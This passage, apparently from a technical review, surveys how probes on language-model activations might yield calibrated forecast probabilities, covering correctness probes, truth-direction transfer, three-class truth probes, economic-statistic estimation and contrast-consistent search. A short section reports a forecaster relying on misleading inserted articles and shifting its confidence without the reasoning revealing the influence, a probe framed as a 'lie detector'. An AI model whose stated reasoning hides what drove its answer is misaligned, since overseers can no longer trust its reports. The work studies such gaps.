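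The conversion is less simple when the probe reads only the prompt, because its reading is then the same whether the model goes on to answer "yes" or "no". Suppose the model answers "yes" in a share s of its attempts, and the event has a probability P. The chance that an attempt is right is

c = sP + (1 − s)(1 − P)

which gives

P = (c + s − 1)/(2s − 1)

If the model answers "yes" in 80% of attempts and the probe's output c is 0.62, P is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.7. If the model answers "yes" half the time, it will be right half the time whatever happens, so c contains no information about the event. This kind of probe therefore works worst on unresolved questions where the model's answers are split almost evenly, because a small error in c then becomes a large error in P.

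For an open-ended question, the probe gives a probability for only one candidate, the one the model names. If the model answers that Yulia Svyrydenko will be Ukraine's next prime minister and the probe reads 0.6, the remaining 0.4 is shared among all other politicians. To get the probability for one of them, a researcher could ask a yes/no question about that person, or insert the person's name as the model's answer and read the probe there. However, the probe has trained only on answers that the model chose itself. The forced-answer method gives a number for each of several candidates, but these are output probabilities, which may also need rescaling.

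Sarfati and colleagues did not test the yes/no conversion, since the answers to OpenForesight's questions are names and places. Difficulty may also be less informative to a probe on yes/no questions, since guessing gets about half of them right.

### Removing and adding evidence

A probe's reading should change when the evidence changes. To test this, Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions with news articles in their prompts and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs of prompts. For each pair, they compared the forecaster's stated confidence, averaged over three attempts, and the text of its reasoning.

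Removing the article moved the stated confidence by more than 0.05 in 460 pairs. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated attempts at the same prompt. The team concluded that these articles had influenced the forecast without visibly affecting the reasoning.

There are two reasons to doubt the exact share. The team measured changes in the reasoning by how much the words and character sequences overlapped, which could miss a small but decisive change, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely". The stated confidence may also have moved by chance. If it varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of three attempts has a standard deviation of 0.08. Some of the 107 movements could then have been unrelated to the missing article.

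In a related experiment, the team added one misleading article, written by Claude, to each of 489 prompts. The forecaster relied on the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and relied on it without mentioning it on only 12 questions.

The team then checked whether an attention probe at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.747 for correctness, followed these changes. Across all 1,792 cases of removed or added articles, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated confidence 83.6% of the time. The size of the probe's movement had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in stated confidence, and 0.215 with the size of the change in the reasoning text, which the team measured only for removed articles. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, the probe's output and the stated confidence still moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

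Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector" for this reason, but the name goes too far because reasoning can omit an influence without containing anything false. They found that the probe and the stated confidence tend to move together. This is reassuring for unresolved questions because it suggests that the probe responds to evidence about the event and not just to the topic. But agreeing with the stated confidence does not make a probe more accurate, and the team did not check against outcomes whether the probe's movements were improvements.

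### Probes trained on other outcomes

A probe can also be trained to predict the event itself, without using the model's answer. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. Their data covered 14,164 records across 11 types of cancer, with 2,282 deaths. They also trained a linear probe on the model's last layer, using 8,126 records labelled with the actual outcomes. The probe's output is the chance of death, so it needs no conversion.

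The probe had an average AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.858 for the probability Qwen gave to its own answer. In paired comparisons, the probe's advantage was 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.017). Rewording the prompt made a bigger difference, raising Qwen's AUROC from 0.828 to 0.858. A conventional classifier trained on text representations from a separate model did about as well as the probe. The probe may therefore have learned what any good classifier could learn from the notes, so its output is not necessarily Qwen's own estimate.

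Like the Eternis forecaster, the model ranked the cases well but was poorly calibrated. It predicted death for 36% of patients when about 16% died. Its Brier score was 0.227, worse than the score of about 0.14 from always predicting the overall death rate. Zhan and colleagues then used labelled patients to choose a new cut-off for each cancer, which raised the model's accuracy from 75.1% to 86.5% without a probe. They did not test a full recalibration, but the result shows that a few known outcomes can substantially improve the accuracy of a model's ordinary output.

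*Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* also includes medical questions, but all of its questions come from exams. It tests PING, a framework for probing frozen models, on MMLU, which covers many subjects, and MedMCQA, which covers medicine. The probes were at least as accurate as the models' written answers and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 96%. One model had been trained to withhold medical information, and its written answers scored zero. Probes on that model recovered 87% of the lost performance.

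The worked example in *Pingkit*, the accompanying software from Tatonetti Lab, shows how this differs from a correctness probe. It averages the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 9B over the whole prompt, then trains a small neural network on 5,000 exam questions to choose between A, B, C and D. The network gives a probability for every option, which would avoid the one-candidate limit for any forecasting question with a fixed list of outcomes. But the 96% is a best case, and PING's results are only indirect evidence about forecasts because exam questions have settled answers.

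For quantities that nobody has measured, the closest precedent is *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025). The three Bank of England researchers gave language models the beginning of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and trained a linear model on the activations at the last token to predict the true figure. They always tested it on counties in states absent from the training data. The same approach could estimate arsenic in an untested district from districts with sampled wells.

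For common statistics such as population, the models' written answers were as good as the probe or better. For rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probe did much better. On average, its rank correlation with the true values was about 0.16 higher than that of the written answers in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A few dozen labelled examples were usually enough to train it. But all these figures were already on record, so the models may have seen some of them. The probe also gives a single estimate, and turning that into a probability would require a measure of its likely error.

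A probe can predict an economic quantity without reflecting an understanding of the economy. *Position* (2024) makes this point with a linear probe for inflation on a small model of central-bank text. The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising prices and lower inflation for sentences about falling prices. The paper proposes sentences about birds as a control, because a probe that tracked inflation should respond to them as it does to random noise. Researchers could test a forecasting probe in a similar way, using questions that share the vocabulary of its training data but are unrelated to the event being forecast.

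Labels can come from forecasts as well as outcomes. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses human forecasts of each event alongside its outcome, so the training data contain probabilities as well as zeros and ones. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to predict the mean, median and quantiles of the numbers that a language model would produce if it made the same forecast many times. Researchers can train such a probe on questions that have not resolved, because the labels come from the model's own output. The probe measures the model's forecast more directly than one fitted to outcomes, but it also reproduces any errors in that forecast.

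## Carrying a probe over from settled facts

Many open questions have few resolved questions like them to fit a probe on. Settled facts are much easier to collect, so a researcher can fit a truth probe on statements with known answers and then apply it to a statement nobody can check yet. A truth probe also doesn't depend on the model's own answer, so the researcher can write one statement for each party in an election and get a reading for every statement.

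### From Paris to an election

Suppose a researcher wants to use a probe to measure a model's credence in "Party X will win the next election". The probe's training set contains statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", labelled true, and "The city of Paris is in Australia", labelled false. These labels come from an atlas, so using them assumes that the model's information matches the atlas. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives a case where it may not. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training text never mentioned Bissau has no information either way, so the label doesn't reflect the model's information.

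The researcher runs each statement through the model and stores one activation vector, usually from a middle layer at the final full stop. This choice assumes that whatever the model computes about the statement's truth has reached that position by that layer.

When the weights w and the constant b are fitted, the probe may pick up features other than truth that also separate the two sets of statements. "Paris" and "France" appear together in text far more often than "Paris" and "Australia", so a probe could score well by detecting familiar pairs. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that probes for how probable a text is do worse than chance on datasets where the true statements tend to be the less probable text, and concludes that models also represent something closer to truth. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, still suspect that truth probes detect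 a mixture of truth and widely accepted belief. If most commentators expect Party X to win, such a probe might detect only that expectation.

Finally, the researcher applies the fitted probe to the election statement. This assumes that predictions move the activations along the same direction as recalled facts, although the model can recall where Paris is and has to infer who will win. It also assumes that the distance along that direction reflects how likely the statement is, although no training example was labeled with a probability such as 70%. The constant b reflects the share of true statements in the training set, and claims about the future may come true at a different rate.

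### Transfer between factual tasks

Researchers can check whether different kinds of statement share a truth direction by training a probe on one kind of settled fact and testing it on another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three other small models. Their simplest statements placed one city in one country. Others added a "not", joined two claims with "and", or required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". They also used equations with one, two or three operations. Some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follow.

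| Training statements | Test statements | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city | One city, with "not" | 4–10 | about 0 |
| One-operation equations | City statements without counting | 25 | 0.96 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 25 | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 25 | 0.82 |
| Two-operation equations | Three-operation equations | 25 | below 0.65 |

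An AUROC of about 0 means the probe ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one, even though the same probe was almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. A probe that detects matching pairs would produce both results, because "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair but is false, and "Paris is not in Australia" contains a mismatched pair but is true.

The inversion disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that flips with "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, while a direction that ignores "not" explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the direction that ignores "not" explained more. A researcher who chose layer 7 for its excellent score on plain statements could therefore get a backwards reading for "Party X will not win the next election". Training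 the probe on statements together with their opposites, which improved transfer in *The Geometry of Truth*, is an easy precaution.

The counting results are probably a better guide to forecasting. A model can recall where Paris is, but to check a count it has to keep track of intermediate results. Forecasting an election seems closer to counting, since it means combining polls, turnout and voting rules. A probe trained on the activations for the five-city statements reached 0.82, so they did contain information about truth, but the two-city probe recovered very little of it. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the poor transfer.

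The probe direction also depends on wording. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple city statements, the new probe directions were nearly perpendicular to those for the statements alone. The researcher should therefore word the election statement exactly like the training statements, which is difficult if the prompt also has to include the latest news.

Bao and colleagues got more encouraging results. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found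 the two directions about equally strong, so its partial success may be partly due to the choice of layer. Still, the trend suggests that transfer could be better in today's much stronger models.

The probes also transferred to statements joined with "and" or "or", and to question answering. On MMLU exam questions, probes trained on simple facts generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Bao and colleagues then used one of these probes to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55% of the answers were right, compared with 64% of those the probe rated above 0.5. These figures imply that the filter removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

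Other results are less encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes that the directions separating right from wrong answers are perpendicular across tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) attributes truth representations to superficial resemblance. Training probes on more varied data may help. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred better than probes trained on one.

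### Facts that changed after the cutoff

No published study appears to have applied a truth probe fitted on settled facts to events that had not yet happened. The closest study looks at facts that changed after a model's training cutoff, which are future events relative to its training data. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company in a given year, such as who coaches the football club PSG in 2026. They counted a fact as changed if the post's holder or the company's owner in April 2026 was different from the one at the model's cutoff.

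Across six models of up to nine billion parameters, a probe for true statements separated facts that had changed from facts that had not with an average AUROC of only 0.55, and a label-free probe reached 0.53. Although neither probe was built for this task, one that tracked the present truth should have separated the two groups at least partly, because the models answered most questions about changed facts wrongly. A truth probe may therefore give a high score to an outdated statement, such as one that names last year's prime minister as the current one.

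A linear probe trained directly on which facts had changed did much better, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.93 on facts outside its training set. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a correctness probe. To check whether it had simply learned which jobs change hands often, Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a formula that uses no activations:

s = 1 − exp(−ρt)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years since then. A coaching job that went to a new person every two years has ρ = 0.5, so after three years s is 0.78. On facts with at least one earlier change, the formula had an AUROC of 0.709 and the probe had an AUROC of 0.905.

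The activations therefore contain information about later changes that the turnover rate does not provide. The team needed labels for those changes to find it, so this is a success for training on outcomes. The truth probes, which were trained without those labels, did not detect it.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained on true and false statements has no output for "not yet determined", because its two probabilities always add up to 1. That is fine for a forecast, since the chances that Party X wins and that it doesn't also add up to 1, but a reading of 0.5 is ambiguous. The evidence in the model may be evenly balanced, the model may have no information about the party, or the probe's direction may have nothing to do with elections. The reading may also be far from 0.5 even when the model has no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that true/false probes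 often confidently rated statements about invented places and medicines as true or false.

They propose three classes instead. A statement is true for a model if the model's support for it reaches a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short. Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. The statement that Party X will win is then "neither" for a model with a credence of 0.7 and for one with a credence of 0.3. The third class avoids a false claim of certainty, but it hides the difference between 0.7 and 0.3, which matters to a forecaster.

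Their probe, sAwMIL (short for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), reads every token of a statement and not just the last. It trains three linear classifiers, one to separate each class from the other two. Training proceeds in steps:

1. A first classifier looks for the tokens that best distinguish its class, without being told which tokens matter.
2. The method labels the highest-scoring tokens as positive examples, but only those in the part that completes the claim, and labels all the others as negative. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia", since the words before it are neither true nor false.
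3. A second classifier trains on all the tokens with these new labels.

A further step converts the three classifiers' scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The method can also return a set of classes, chosen to contain the right one a fixed share of the time, such as 90%. A set containing both "true" and "neither" signals doubt. On 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, sAwMIL outperformed the true/false probes and transferred better between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites.

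However, the training examples for "neither" were statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". The third classifier may have learned to detect unfamiliar names. "Party X will win the next election" would normally name a real party, so the classifier might not put it in the same class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest facts from after the training cutoff as more natural examples.

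*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect a difference. It compares invented statements with statements from fiction, which probably appear in the training text. Both kinds are neither true nor false of the real world, but treating the invented ones as true generally disturbed a model's other beliefs more, so familiarity matters even among statements with the same label.

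In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use sAwMIL to study how firmly models hold beliefs. They interpret "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended belief. For each believed statement P, they probe sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is any other statement the model does not disbelieve. The stability of P is the share of these sentences in which P's probability stays above a threshold. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable of two equally probable beliefs tended to move more when they challenged the model in conversation.

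This supports stability as a measure for settled facts. But because the "neither" class again came from invented names, "suspended belief" here mostly means that the model has no information about the thing named. A forecaster who has read the polls and gives Party X a 60% chance has information but is still uncertain.

One could still try to extract a credence from three classes by dropping "neither" and rescaling the other two probabilities to sum to 1. If the probe gives 0.14 for "true", 0.06 for "false" and 0.80 for "neither", the rescaled probability of "true" is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.06) = 0.70. Dies and colleagues do not rescale in their main measure, so any probability assigned to "neither" counts against a belief. Rescaling seems more natural for a future event, but it divides one small number by another, so a small error in either would change the result a lot.

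### What a model lacks and what nobody can know

The share of wells with too much arsenic already has a value, so more knowledge could remove all uncertainty about it. Some uncertainty about the next election might remain however much one knew, because the result may not yet be settled. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric, and a single credence doesn't separate them.

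Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with a probe. The next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is almost fixed, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are good, and no amount of knowledge would leave only one. Since nobody can label ordinary text this way by hand, the team used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. When a small model was uncertain about a word, they labelled its uncertainty epistemic if the large model was nearly certain, and aleatoric if the large model was also uncertain.

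The probe read only the small model's activations. To keep it from just measuring the small model's uncertainty, the team compared words on which that model's entropy was about the same. With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 65B as the large one, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy alone. The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia, scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and questions from online forums. These scores leave out the borderline words. Including them lowered accuracy on Wikipedia from the high 80s to about 75%.

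Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They gave the small model a copy of the prompt completed with one of its own guesses, then had it complete the prompt again. The model should be more likely to copy the guess when it lacks the relevant knowledge. This method worked less well (AUROC around 0.7 with LLaMA 7B) and failed on Pythia, another family of models.

The labels are seriously limited for unresolved questions because the larger model can't predict the arsenic levels either, so the method would label the wells as unknowable along with the election. Much of what the method labels aleatoric in ordinary text also reflects freedom in how to continue a sentence, not chance in the world. The probe is better suited to the narrower purpose of indicating whether a low-confidence forecast comes from missing information that a larger model would have.

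Another approach is to look for a sign that a question has no available answer. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave models a passage and a question that the passage either did or did not answer. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones to get a direction. They then tested it on SelfAware, a set that includes questions without a scientific consensus and questions of taste. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, was between 46 and 57. The score rose to between 71 and 79 after they reset the cut-off using examples from SelfAware, so the direction carried over fairly well even though the scale of its scores did not.

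Pushing the activations far enough along this direction made the models decline to answer about 95% of the time even when the passage contained the answer. The direction is therefore closely tied to declining, so a high reading on the election question might only show that the model is inclined not to answer, and would not indicate which party is ahead. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) treats questions about the future as a separate class, such as which stock will perform best in 2030, but identifies them by prompting, not with a probe.

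### Estimating county and company statistics

Buckmann and colleagues trained linear models on activations to estimate economic statistics, and also tried to do this without labelled examples of the target statistic. Their data covered 3,142 US counties, 1,986 listed US companies, and regions of Britain, Germany and the European Union. The main results come from Llama 3 8B, with a linear model fitted to the 4,096 activations at its 25th layer. The table gives rank correlations with the true values when labels were available.

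| Statistic | Linear model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| County mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Company total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Company cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Company price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

For most county statistics, the written answers clustered on a few values, while the linear model's estimates varied from county to county. The researchers also compared counties within the same state, in case the linear model had learned only that some states are richer or healthier than others. It still did better than the written answers in most states on every statistic they could test except population. QwQ-32B, which reasons before answering, also did worse than a linear model on most statistics, even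 though it used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the model it was built on.

The team then tried estimating a statistic without any labels for it. They trained a small neural network on every other statistic in a dataset and applied it to the one left out, much as a truth probe trained on statements about cities might be applied to statements about elections. This should have worked if the activations represented "high" and "low" in the same way for every statistic, but it usually did worse than the written answers. Training on the same statistic from other countries, such as using British and European unemployment to estimate American unemployment, also did worse on average.

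The successful approach trained the network on correct figures for the other statistics and on the model's own written answers for the missing one, treated as if they were true values. The network's estimates beat the written answers for almost every statistic, with a rank correlation 0.072 higher on average. This can work because many of the errors in the written answers are haphazard, and a network that fits the overall pattern between activations and answers averages some of them out. It can't remove an error that all the answers share, because it learns that error too.

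A similar method for forecasting would combine resolved questions, labelled with their outcomes, with open questions, labelled with the model's stated probabilities. It might smooth out random variation in those probabilities but would keep any general overconfidence about the open questions.

Buckmann and colleagues also trained a probe on state figures and used it to estimate the same figures for counties. This is a realistic test because official statistics often exist only for large areas. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the models' written answers for most statistics, but for population they were worse than random with the Llama models. In a separate test, they hid some known values and filled them in with standard statistical methods. Adding the models' activations to the other data reduced the average error for US counties by 14%.

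The researchers could not score estimates for areas without local data. Most of the scores they report are rank correlations, which would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the true value. Estimates of arsenic in untested wells have to get the levels right as well as the order, because the question is how many wells exceed a legal limit.

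## Fitting a probe from logical consistency alone

Researchers can also fit a probe directly to open questions, without labels from resolved questions or settled facts. Nobody knows whether the Rhine at Kaub will fall below 80 centimetres in August 2027, but the chance that it will and the chance that it won't must add up to 1. Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a training method based on this rule. CCS works well on many settled yes/no questions, but it pushes a credence of 70% towards certainty.

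### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from contrast pairs. The researcher completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", runs both texts through the frozen model, and stores the last-token activations, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

These two vectors differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe could make every pair add up to 1 just by giving 1 to each "Yes" and 0 to each "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" vector from every h⁺ and the average "No" vector from every h⁻:

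x⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺

x⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

A linear probe then turns x⁺ into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and x⁻ into p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference on the left is the consistency term, which is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The squared minimum is the confidence term, which is 0 when one of them is 0. The final probability for "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

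Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ in every pair doesn't change the loss, so whether a high reading means "yes" or "no" depends on the random starting weights. Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways and kept the better accuracy, which requires labels. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) therefore calls the method semi-supervised and proposes an extra stage of training to break the symmetry.

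Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the probe's sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so "both are true" must be false and "at least one is true" must be true. The idea also applies to open questions, because "the Rhine and the Danube will both fall below their marks" can't be more likely than either part alone. If the probe usually gives such combinations higher readings than their parts, its sign is reversed.

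On ten sets of settled questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the team put absurd wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. All of these questions had clear answers, and the team listed calibrated probabilities and less clear-cut questions as future work.

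### The push towards certainty

Suppose the model's credence that the Rhine will fall below the mark is 0.7, and the probe recovers it exactly. The pair (0.7, 0.3) sums to 1, so the consistency term is zero, but the confidence term still penalizes the 0.3.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
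| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting 0.95 would cut the probe's loss on this question by a factor of 36, even though nothing about the river or the model has changed. Two philosophers make this argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), using a pair of probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, that training pushes to 0.99 and 0.01. They conclude that CCS could at best show which statements a model believes, not how strongly it believes them.

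A different confidence term would not solve the problem. For any consistent pair (q, 1 − q), a loss computed from the two probabilities alone depends only on q, so the same values of q minimize it for every question, whatever the model's credence. The Brier score avoids this because it includes the outcome, so the q that minimizes its expected value depends on the true chance. As the philosophers point out, a proper scoring rule needs truth values, which CCS was designed to do without.

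A linear probe can't adjust its answer to each question separately, so some differences between questions remain. The simplest way to make it more confident is to scale up all its weights. Multiplying them by 3.5 (with b at zero) turns 0.7 into 0.95 and 0.6 into 0.80, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This ruins the calibration but preserves the ranking, so a researcher with some resolved questions could use them to correct the calibration.

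Training can also change the direction, which is harder to repair. A direction that tracks credence gives many readings in the middle, each of which adds to the loss, while one that splits the texts sharply into two groups has almost no loss. Suppose some questions ask whether a leader will resign and others ask whether a leader will stay. Exactly one text in every pair describes no change, so a probe could reach a very low loss by detecting the status quo, however likely the change was.

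*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most of the methods tested picked up political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. A label-free probe for election forecasts could well pick up political leaning too.

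Experiments confirm that the outputs of CCS are a poor guide to how sure one should be. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) fitted CCS probes to UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question, and its decoder, which produces the answer. The encoder probe gave more confident outputs but was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. They recommend no longer interpreting these outputs as probabilities, but *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still treats the output as a model's internal estimate of the truth.

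The two philosophers also tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, using simple facts and their negations. According to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, their shorter account of the work, the linear probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004 but accuracies of only 53% to 56%. With losses that low, the probes typically assigned a probability of about 0.94 or more to one statement in a pair and about 0.06 or less to the other, yet they were right only about half the time. A researcher without labels would have seen the low loss but could not have measured the accuracy.

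### Training without the confidence term

Without the confidence term, which causes the distortion, the loss is zero for (0.7, 0.3), but it is also zero for (0.5, 0.5). A probe with all its weights at zero therefore gets a perfect score, because it gives 0.5 for every text.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested whether blocking this solution would be enough in Llama-2-7B. They tried two precautions, separately and together. One was to fix the length of w so that the weights could not shrink to zero, and the other was to remove directions in which the training activations did not vary. On statements about cities, the full method was right 99% of the time. With only the consistency term, accuracy fell to 70%, and it stayed between 67% and 77% with either or both precautions. When they dropped the consistency term instead, accuracy was still 98%.

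The probe therefore finds the right direction mainly because of the confidence term. Schouten and Bloem explain that without it, training settles on directions along which the activations barely vary. The probe then gives every statement a probability close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to nearly 1 whatever the statements say. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and in contrast pairs the difference between true and false is often one of these. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also suggests that the contrast pairs matter more than the consistency loss.

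Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the amount of variation. In simplified form, the probe minimises

average of (w·x⁺ + w·x⁻)² / average of [(w·x⁺)² + (w·x⁻)²]

This ratio is 0 when the two scores in each pair are exact opposites and 2 when they are equal. A direction with little variation no longer has an advantage, because the denominator shrinks along with the numerator. The best direction is found by solving a standard eigenproblem and doesn't depend on random starting weights. On the city statements, this direction matched CCS's 99%.

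This version looks better suited to open questions, although Schouten and Bloem did not test it on any. Multiplying w by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so nothing pushes a reading of 0.7 towards 0.95. For the same reason, the ratio can't determine whether a given score should count as 0.7 or 0.95, which means the probe ranks questions but does not fix the scale of their scores.

### Questions with lopsided odds

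Even a perfect direction would not be enough, because subtracting the averages removes information that a forecaster needs. Suppose a model gives half the questions in a set a 10% chance and the other half a 30% chance, and that the activations along w equal the log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p))

The log-odds are then −2.20 and −0.85, with an average of −1.52. Subtracting the average leaves −0.67 and +0.67, which convert back to probabilities of 0.34 and 0.66. The probe now gives half the events a probability of 0.66, though the model treats all of them as unlikely. The confidence term then raises the 0.66 further.

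Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of questions with each answer. Researchers can't balance open questions that way because the answers are unknown. They could instead include two versions of each question, one asking whether the river will fall below the mark and the other whether it will stay at or above it. The average log-odds would then be zero if the model's credences were consistent, but the probe might learn to detect the difference in wording.

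Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced training sets. In one experiment, the probe had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. In another, they varied the share of correct solutions to maths problems from 0% to 100%. None of the methods they tried was reliable, including CCS and a simpler one that uses the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Combining several label-free probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly.

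Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) propose a fix for a related problem in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They added one of two random words to the end of each text about a film review, and CCS separated the texts by the added word instead of by whether they described the review correctly. Its accuracy with Mistral-7B was 53%. They then averaged the two activation vectors in each pair, grouped pairs with similar averages, and subtracted each group's "Yes" average from its "Yes" vectors and its "No" average from its "No" vectors. Accuracy rose to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on labels.

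On forecasting questions, this repair could make the loss of base rates worse. If the groups corresponded to topics, the probe would centre each topic on 50%. Questions about earthquakes and re-elections would then have the same average reading, even if the model assigned earthquakes a far lower probability.

### Adding an "uncertain" verdict

*Does It Know?*, a 2023 workshop paper, extends CCS with uncertainty-detecting CCS (UCCS), which trains a probe on unlabelled text to sort statements into true, false and uncertain. The paper tests UCCS as a selective classifier, which answers only when it is confident enough. Leaving out the statements marked uncertain made the remaining true/false classifications more accurate across a range of models and tasks.

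To test the "uncertain" class, the paper introduces Temporally Measured Events (TYMES), a small dataset of true and falsified facts from several years of news articles. Each fact is dated, so a researcher who knows a model's training cutoff can select the facts that came later. These are future events for the model, and testing on them is the closest label-free probing has come to forecasting.

However, detecting that an event lies beyond the cutoff is easier than estimating its probability. A probe that marked every statement about later events as uncertain would correctly detect the limit of the model's knowledge, but it would be useless for forecasting, because a good forecaster can still judge some of those statements very likely and others very unlikely. The "uncertain" class puts all of these statements together, as "neither" does in the three-class truth probes.

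Canavan and colleagues ran a related test with Llama 3.1 70B. They mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low and the value judgements in between. None of the methods did this reliably. Value judgements differ from unresolved questions because no future event will settle them. Still, the result suggests that a middling score from a label-free probe does not reliably indicate doubt.

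### Recovering probabilities of dice rolls

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) use the same rule about complementary events but do not reward certainty. They tested their method on dice, where the right credence is known and is usually neither 0 nor 1.

Their training set had 1,728 questions, such as how likely 8 rolls of a 10-sided die are to add up to more than 15. Each came with a question about its complement, in this case a total of 15 or less. They ran every question through Gemma-2-9b and stored the activations at the last token in the last layer as the question's embedding.

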